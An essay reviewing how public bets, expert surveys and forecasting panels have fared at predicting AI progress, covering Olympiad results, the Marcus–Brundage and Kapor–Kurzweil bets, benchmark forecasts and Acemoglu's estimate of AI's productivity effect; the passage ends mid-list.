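In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, but took up to three days. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 within the time limits. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

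The threshold for gold was 35 points, so one point less would have meant silver. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved in Yudkowsky's favour that December, after Christiano confirmed the result. Traders had argued over whether a new model that excelled on an old exam should count. Christiano had said no, because a system built after the contest might have seen the answers.

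Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought gold was unlikely. His squared error was 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85, both much worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. One reader of the original post gave 30%, on the intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Christiano's doubts were common at the time, and panels of forecasters gave similar or lower odds.

His forecast about the hardest problem did better. He defined the hardest problem as the sixth, unless the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, in which case it was the third. The exception applied in 2024, when Google's system solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 the hardest was the sixth, and both companies failed to solve it. So nobody met the condition, though the 2024 result depended on how he had defined "hardest".

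The gap between his two forecasts matters because gold depends partly on which problems come up. Christiano had pointed out that four or five solved problems can be enough, and that AI would have four chances to get an easy set. A reader who had won a silver medal and later sat on the jury of another contest agreed, noting that in 2015 a specialised program might have solved the first five problems by methods that need little insight. Something like this happened in 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one Google had solved the year before, and the sixth was significantly harder.

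At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems. The companies received the questions only after the human contestants had finished, and nobody could intervene while the systems worked, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) distinguishes these two results, marked by the organisers, from the perfect scores an investor reported for four other models, whose answers were marked by AI agents. The forecast about the hardest problem had expired a year earlier, so Christiano still gets credit for it.

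Besiroglu has since switched to betting on rapid AI progress. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists Besiroglu's bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, for at most $100,000 each. The odds are 3:1 in Besiroglu's favour, so he needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. The Olympiad results don't settle this bet, because contest problems, unlike research problems, are known to have solutions that a teenager can find in a few hours.

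### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, prefers to bet on general ability. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Musk never replied.

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

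Marcus profits on average if his chance of winning is above 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. Both men say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. Each has promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. The calculation still holds if each man cares about how much money goes to his preferred cause.

The two will choose the judges together, and the judges will have a lot of discretion. They can credit AI with a task that nobody has built a system for, provided the task looks feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

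The assessments below are for the end of 2027, as things stand in October 2026.

| Task | Prospects |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Likely |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Very likely |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to *New York Times* standard, without obvious fabrications | Likely |
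| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Very likely |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Uncertain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Doubtful |
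| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Uncertain |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify | Likely |

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of these tasks by the end of that year. One year into the three-year bet, Taylor judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

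The reading, viewing and writing tasks depend mostly on reliability. A program can look up every case it cites in a legal brief before it delivers the document. Courts keep catching lawyers with invented citations because people file unchecked drafts, but the bet is about what AI can do when somebody sets it up properly. The same kind of checking would help with obituaries. Models can already process hours of video, so the least certain part of the film task is recognizing when to laugh.

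The wording of two of the tasks makes them harder than they look. "Almost any" video game includes fast action games as well as small puzzles. Professional programmers rarely write "bug-free" code. If each thousand lines has only a 5% chance of containing a bug, a 10,000-line program has about a 60% chance of having none. The difficulty of this task depends largely on whether the judges take "bug-free" literally.

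Translating proofs has the clearest test. After Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage suggested that AI should have to translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, each relying only on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass that test only 36% of the time. But progress has been fast. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. announced that its system had taken three weeks to finish a computer-checked proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, a project that human experts had been working on for 18 months. People helped the system by laying out the steps.

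Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three that call for prize-winning work. Part of the difficulty with books and screenplays is judging them, since critics disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer even when a person wrote it. Science may be his best chance. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, but people chose the problem and designed the program to solve it. AI's progress in mathematics also raises the question of whether the judges should count a theorem as a scientific discovery.

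If each of the seven easier tasks has a 90% chance of success, each of the three hardest has a 30% chance, and all ten are independent, Brundage wins about 40% of the time. Even if he were certain to succeed on the seven easier tasks, he would need a 55% chance on each of the three hardest to reach 91%, and more if the same strict judges are likely to fail him on all three. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. A higher estimate is justified now, but one far below 91%. At 40%, Marcus's charities gain $11,200 on average, so the bet would be a good one for Marcus even if he lost it.

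A win for Marcus might be weak evidence for the scepticism that made him famous. He could win if AI reads novels, drafts briefs, checks proofs and programs better than most professionals but has not written a great book. The list also leaves out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which was in an earlier version of his. He and Brundage dropped the physical tasks because hardware is unpredictable and Brundage knew less about robots. As the seven milestones showed, a sceptic would have been safest betting against AI on those tasks.

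### Kapor against Kurzweil

The oldest open bet concerns the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass it by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

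Turing left most of the details open, so the two men wrote their own. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of three appoints three judges and three human "foils", people whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor each get one seat on the committee, and those two members choose the third.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial.
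3. The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and all may lie about their lives.
4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

The computer has to pass both parts, by the end of 2029.

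The ranking makes this stricter than it sounds. A computer indistinguishable from a person would have a one-in-two chance of coming in the top two of four, or slightly better because ties count in its favour. It would therefore fail a large minority of trials by bad luck. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. The committee will have to deal with this omission, which could decide the bet.

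Published claims that a computer has passed "the Turing test" don't settle the bet, since only a session under these rules counts. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. The Daily Dot pointed out that the conversations lasted five minutes. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in accepting the result, but he was unimpressed and published a transcript of his own chat with the program. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

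Better evidence came in 2025 from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges talked to a person and a computer at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. But these conversations also lasted five minutes, and the bet requires two hours. If judges have a 5% chance of detecting a computer in each five-minute stretch, it will get through two hours only 29% of the time.

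A two-hour interview also gives a judge time to try tricks that expose language models, such as asking for something most people would find tedious or impossible. The computer has to seem slow, bored or ignorant when a person would be. Companies have little reason to train a model for this, since their customers want quick, knowledgeable assistants that don't pretend to be people. But Kurzweil needs only one suitable system, and he can choose it himself. He can also call a session before 2029 if he finds the money, although the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one.

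Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil. A Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) opened stood at 85% for him in October 2025, and on Manifold he was at 63% in February 2025. With three years left and no obvious technical barrier, he is likely to win, but he could still lose because of an awkward committee, sharp judges or bad luck in the rankings.

If Kurzweil wins, it will not be quite for the reason he gave. He expected engineers to build a machine that could pass by reverse-engineering the human brain, but language models came from predicting text. Kapor argued that a computer without a human body and feelings could not pass for someone who had them. Machines may lack both, as he expected, and still be able to pass.

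## Do panels of experts underestimate AI progress?

Panels of forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at written tests after 2021, and superforecasters underestimated it more than domain experts did. The panels have done better on other questions. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach about as many milestones by early 2023 as it did, and forecasters who made one-year predictions at the end of 2024 were close on most benchmarks.

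A bet such as Caplan's records one person's opinion, usually on a question he chose himself. When hundreds of people answer the same questions, their answers show whether the whole field was surprised or just one economist.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

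Four of those questions concerned AI's results in tests. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages of text. The fourth was about gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
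|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The domain experts' forecast for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's 8%, so he was a typical expert on this question. The superforecasters put the chance of gold by that date at about 2.3%.

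Yet over all the resolved questions, domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Climate technology helps to explain how the superforecasters caught up. The domain experts were more optimistic about it, as they were about AI, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Domain experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

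Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

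### Why 9.7% is not a measure of calibration

To check whether the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, we have to count the events that didn't happen as well as those that did. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and ten of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated, even though she gave the ten events that happened an average chance of only 10%. So the superforecasters' low forecasts for events that happened do not show that they made AI progress sound ten times less likely than it was.

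The tournament results are more worrying than that example, because participants were not forecasting a list of unlikely events. For the Olympiad, they gave a range of years in which AI might win gold. If each percentage in the table is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the real one, then a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and so average 50% over many questions.

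The four results were far from independent, since the same advance in language models drove all four. If they count as a single event, the superforecasters' average of 9.7% makes it a one-in-ten surprise, and the domain experts' 24.6% makes it a one-in-four surprise. If they were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less only about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. The correct odds are somewhere between these, so the results are decent evidence against the superforecasters and rather weak evidence against the experts.

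More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### AI researchers' dates for human-level AI

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian financial news site, gives the year by which researchers as a group thought there was an even chance of it:

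| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those surveys. The 2023 questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a change in the questions doesn't explain the shift.

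These revisions mean that researchers now think the earlier dates were too late, but they may have been right the first time. Nobody will know until such machines arrive, but the direction of the revisions provides a weaker test. If forecasters make full use of what they know, their next revision is as likely to be later as earlier. All three revisions here were towards an earlier date, which would happen by chance one time in eight. This is only weak evidence of a pessimistic bias.

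The sample may not be representative. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, they had 1,580 respondents. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about their field. The answers were also 21 months old when they appeared.

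The wording of the question matters even more. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation*, instead of every *task*. In December 2024 they gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years after the date for tasks. These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. In the 2023 survey the gap was wider, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

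Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone gave contradictory answers. The survey paper can't explain why the gap is so large, but it suggests that differences in definitions and wording may be part of the reason. People can cite the survey as evidence that experts expect human-level AI in 16 years or in 72.

A subtler choice of wording also has an effect. Some respondents name the year by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others get fixed periods, such as 20 years, and state the chance for each. The second method tends to produce later dates. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers, average all the curves and find where the average crosses 50%, so the published date may not be one that any respondent gave. The process involves enough choices that AI Impacts (2024) published a report on it by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse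 survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### Milestones whose dates have passed

The same surveys also cover narrower tasks with nearer dates, which are a better test because some of those dates have passed. In 2023 Patrick Levermore scored the forecasts of the researchers surveyed in 2016 on 32 such tasks. By his count, their forecasts implied that nine would have happened by then, and ten had. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Multiplying their predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. On this evidence, the researchers had no general bias towards pessimism.

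But that average combines large errors in both directions. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's staff by about 2022, which still hasn't happened. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, but that hardly explains an error of 25 years.

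The 2023 survey's milestones have mostly not fallen due. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers, reports at least an even chance by 2028 that AI will do several things, including these:

- build a website that processes payments, from scratch and without help
- create a song that people cannot distinguish from a new one by a popular musician
- download a large language model and fine-tune it, also without help

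AI coding agents can very probably do both programming tasks already. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because "an even chance by 2028" is quite compatible with success in 2025 or 2026.

### The monthly panel

Surveys taken every few years are too infrequent for a field that changes as fast as AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions every month. Its members are experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

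In a survey at the end of 2025, experts forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

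A comment below the institute's article makes this result look less dramatic. The section had 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the panel answered, the top four models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. Luck may have played a part, since a model with a one-in-five chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. The experts' medians were still wrong under the terms of the question, which count the best score. However, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

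In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures this length, called the time horizon, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

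The public's median was therefore too low before the survey had ended, and the other two groups' medians are close to being exceeded. To go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. That was roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, but progress has since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this measure was doubling about every four months, which would take it to about six hours by the end of the year. METR described its June figures for a later OpenAI model as not robust, so as of October it is still formally unsettled whether those two medians were too low.

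The panel's AGI forecasts are harder to check. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts give it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

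Panellists have become less sceptical. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

Forecasting panels may also have underestimated how soon AI would compete with superforecasters. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. The panel's median dates for AI to beat superforecasters on it were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically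 indistinguishable from superforecasters. The forecasts have not failed yet, because they were about when AI would beat superforecasters rather than match them, but 2033 looks very late. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already complained about how the institute summarised the panel's views. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report "tells a very different story".

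The institute's summaries had drawn complaints before. In 2025 it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

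### Forecasts for the year ahead

Annual forecasts give quicker feedback. In 2021 a researcher commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores through the forecasting company Hypermind. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the results after the first year were at the far high end of what forecasters had thought possible. The researcher and the experts they had talked to also underestimated progress. The same jump in MATH scores persuaded Barnett in 2022 to lower his estimate of his chance of winning his bets.

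By the end of 2024 forecasters had adjusted. The website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with what happened:

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
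| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters had some luck with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the top score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

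The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the abilities of AI. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model would struggle to score much above 84% legitimately. The median forecast was 88%.

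Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of including the result. These ranges measure calibration much more directly than the 9.7% figure, because they count hits as well as misses. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges included the result. However, this covers only five outcomes, and most participants gave no range.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than the AI Impacts respondents did. Those who expected it by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, though the difference could be chance.

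Even this group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% confidence ranges included the result. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but a forecaster who knew that and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

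Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third of the 421 and made similar mistakes. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue prediction, about $17 billion, was too low. As she says, people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

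Her predictions for 2026 suggest that she didn't overcorrect. In January she forecast that the same three companies would have $110 billion in combined annualised revenue by December, with an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. According to press reports, Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI had passed $40 billion by mid-August, which puts those two companies at more than $105 billion with over four months left in the year.

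She also named ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her view of them on 13 August:

- **Done:** playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad.
- **Probably or arguably done:** making a passable two-hour visual novel, and writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She had given the paper only a 20% chance. AI systems have proved new theorems, but she is not sure they can explain them well enough for a journal.
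- **Unclear or close:** organising a child's birthday party, and making a coherent four-minute video.
- **Not done:** organising a wedding for 100 guests, playing the card game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player, making a film of festival quality, and writing an excellent ten-hour text adventure.

Cotra thinks milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted, but her probabilities have held up better than that suggests. They implied that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of December (four of the easier ones and one of the harder), and by August it had completed between two and four. She also admits choosing tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. She considers the wedding task, the one on her list that most resembles ordinary work, "very clearly far" from done.

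### When the expected date moves later

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus can change their predictions at any time, so the date of a forecast matters. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users to predict the best result by 2025. When the question closed, the crowd's forecast was 95%, close to the correct answer of 94.8%, but OpenAI had published that result more than three months earlier. Only the crowd's forecasts from 2021 and 2022 could show whether it had expected such rapid progress.

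Metaculus also has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on MMLU and on programming problems, and assemble a model car from its parts. The crowd's median date was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and had moved later, to about 2033, by late 2025, even though AI had won gold at the Olympiad in between. By July 2026 it had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. The median that month for a less demanding question, about "weakly general" AI, was August 2028.

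Some slippage in a forecast date is normal and doesn't necessarily mean the crowd had been too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. Her even-chance date is always between six and seven years away, so it moves back by a year for every year that AGI fails to arrive, even though her opinion hasn't changed. The Metaculus date moved back by roughly the nineteen months that passed between the end of 2024 and July 2026. The AI Impacts dates moved earlier, which is a much stronger sign that people had changed their minds.

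The model car task may also help explain why Metaculus forecasters did not bring their date forward in 2025. Better mathematics does not help a robot fit small parts together, so forecasters who were surprised by the Olympiad results had no reason to expect capable robot hands any sooner.

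## Have forecasts of small economic impact held up?

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the economy have held up better than forecasts that it would fail exams. By late 2026, AI companies' revenue had risen sharply and more than a fifth of American firms used AI, but US productivity was growing at about its average rate since 1947. Even so, the economist who bet on slow productivity growth in the 2020s will probably lose, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with AI.

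### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, produced the best-known estimate of a small effect. He circulated it in spring 2024 and published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). It estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise just because firms buy more equipment for each worker, but total factor productivity rises only if the economy produces more from the same labour and capital.

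Acemoglu relies on a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. He needed four inputs:

1. **Tasks affected.** About 20% of US work consists of tasks that language models, or software built on them, could speed up a lot. The figure comes from a 2023 study by OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
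2. **Tasks worth automating.** Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. **Labour saved.** AI reduces the labour needed by 27%, the average from two experiments (14% for customer service and 40% for writing).
4. **Labour's share of costs.** Wages make up about 53.5% of the cost of the work, so the total saving is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%.

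The gain is therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the maximum at 0.71%.

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks with a clear standard of success, and he expected AI to save less on work that depends on context and has no obvious right answer, so he reduced the gain to 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives this as about 0.05% a year and reports his estimate that GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. The GDP figure is higher because firms would also invest more.

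The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The input most likely to be badly wrong therefore matters most. The table shows the effect of changing each of the first three inputs in turn.

| Assumption changed | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour saved is 40%, as in the writing experiment | 0.98% |
| AI affects 40% of tasks | 1.3% |
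| All the affected tasks are worth automating | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 8.6% |

The share worth automating has the most room to rise and the weakest source. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system made for one job. In the study's example, a camera to check a small bakery's ingredients would cost far more than the few minutes of a baker's time it saved. The same bakery can rent a language model for a few dollars a month and use it for orders, accounts and advertisements, but it would still have to check the results, which takes time.

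Economists who use the same formula with other inputs get very different answers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that measure about 40% of GDP is exposed, but the projected gain by 2035 is only 1.5% because firms adopt AI gradually. The formula gives a small effect only if adoption is slow or the savings are small.

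### New tasks and faster research

Acemoglu's critics mostly object to what he left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it.

One of these is new work. Most people in rich countries do jobs that technology created, and David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A calculation based on the cost of existing tasks in 1940 would have missed all of these jobs. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks may be harmful. If one company pays for AI to manipulate customers and another pays for AI to protect them, both payments add to GDP and nobody is better off. The slow arrival of new work also supports his forecast, since 60% over 78 years averages less than 8 percentage points a decade.

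Faster research could matter more because it raises output again every year, whereas making a task cheaper raises it only once. If AI-assisted research added half a percentage point to annual growth, output would be 5% higher after ten years, and the gap would keep growing. Acemoglu did not expect this to matter within the ten years his estimate covers. He may be right even if AI makes great discoveries, since a new drug usually takes about a decade to get from the laboratory to patients. Leaving out faster research is a much stronger objection to using his estimate to predict the 2040s.

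The list of affected tasks also dates from 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that a list made today would surely be longer.

Still, cheap AI for some tasks would not make the whole economy grow quickly. If AI did a fifth of all work for free and the rest stayed the same, costs would fall by 20%, so the economy could produce 25% more with the same resources. This enormous gain would happen only once, and afterwards the other four-fifths of the work would limit growth.

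### Why adoption could take decades

Any estimate of the share of tasks worth automating within ten years is a guess about adoption. Narayanan, who describes the spread of a technology as a sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion, argued for slow adoption with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI's capabilities may improve quickly, but argue that its economic effects will still take decades because people and organisations change slowly.

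The forecasters' main historical example is electricity. Around 1900, nearly 20 years after the first central power stations, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took another 20 years to reach half. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories, new managers and differently trained workers.

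Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, for several reasons:

- A product has to be reliable, while a demonstration only has to work once. Hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and independent researchers then found that it missed two-thirds of cases.
- Organisations learn how to use a tool by trial and error, and where mistakes can kill people they have to go slowly. Most of the predictive software in medicine, insurance and criminal justice still uses statistical methods that are decades old.
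- Figures for the number of users exaggerate how much people use AI. In one American survey from 2024, about 40% of adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

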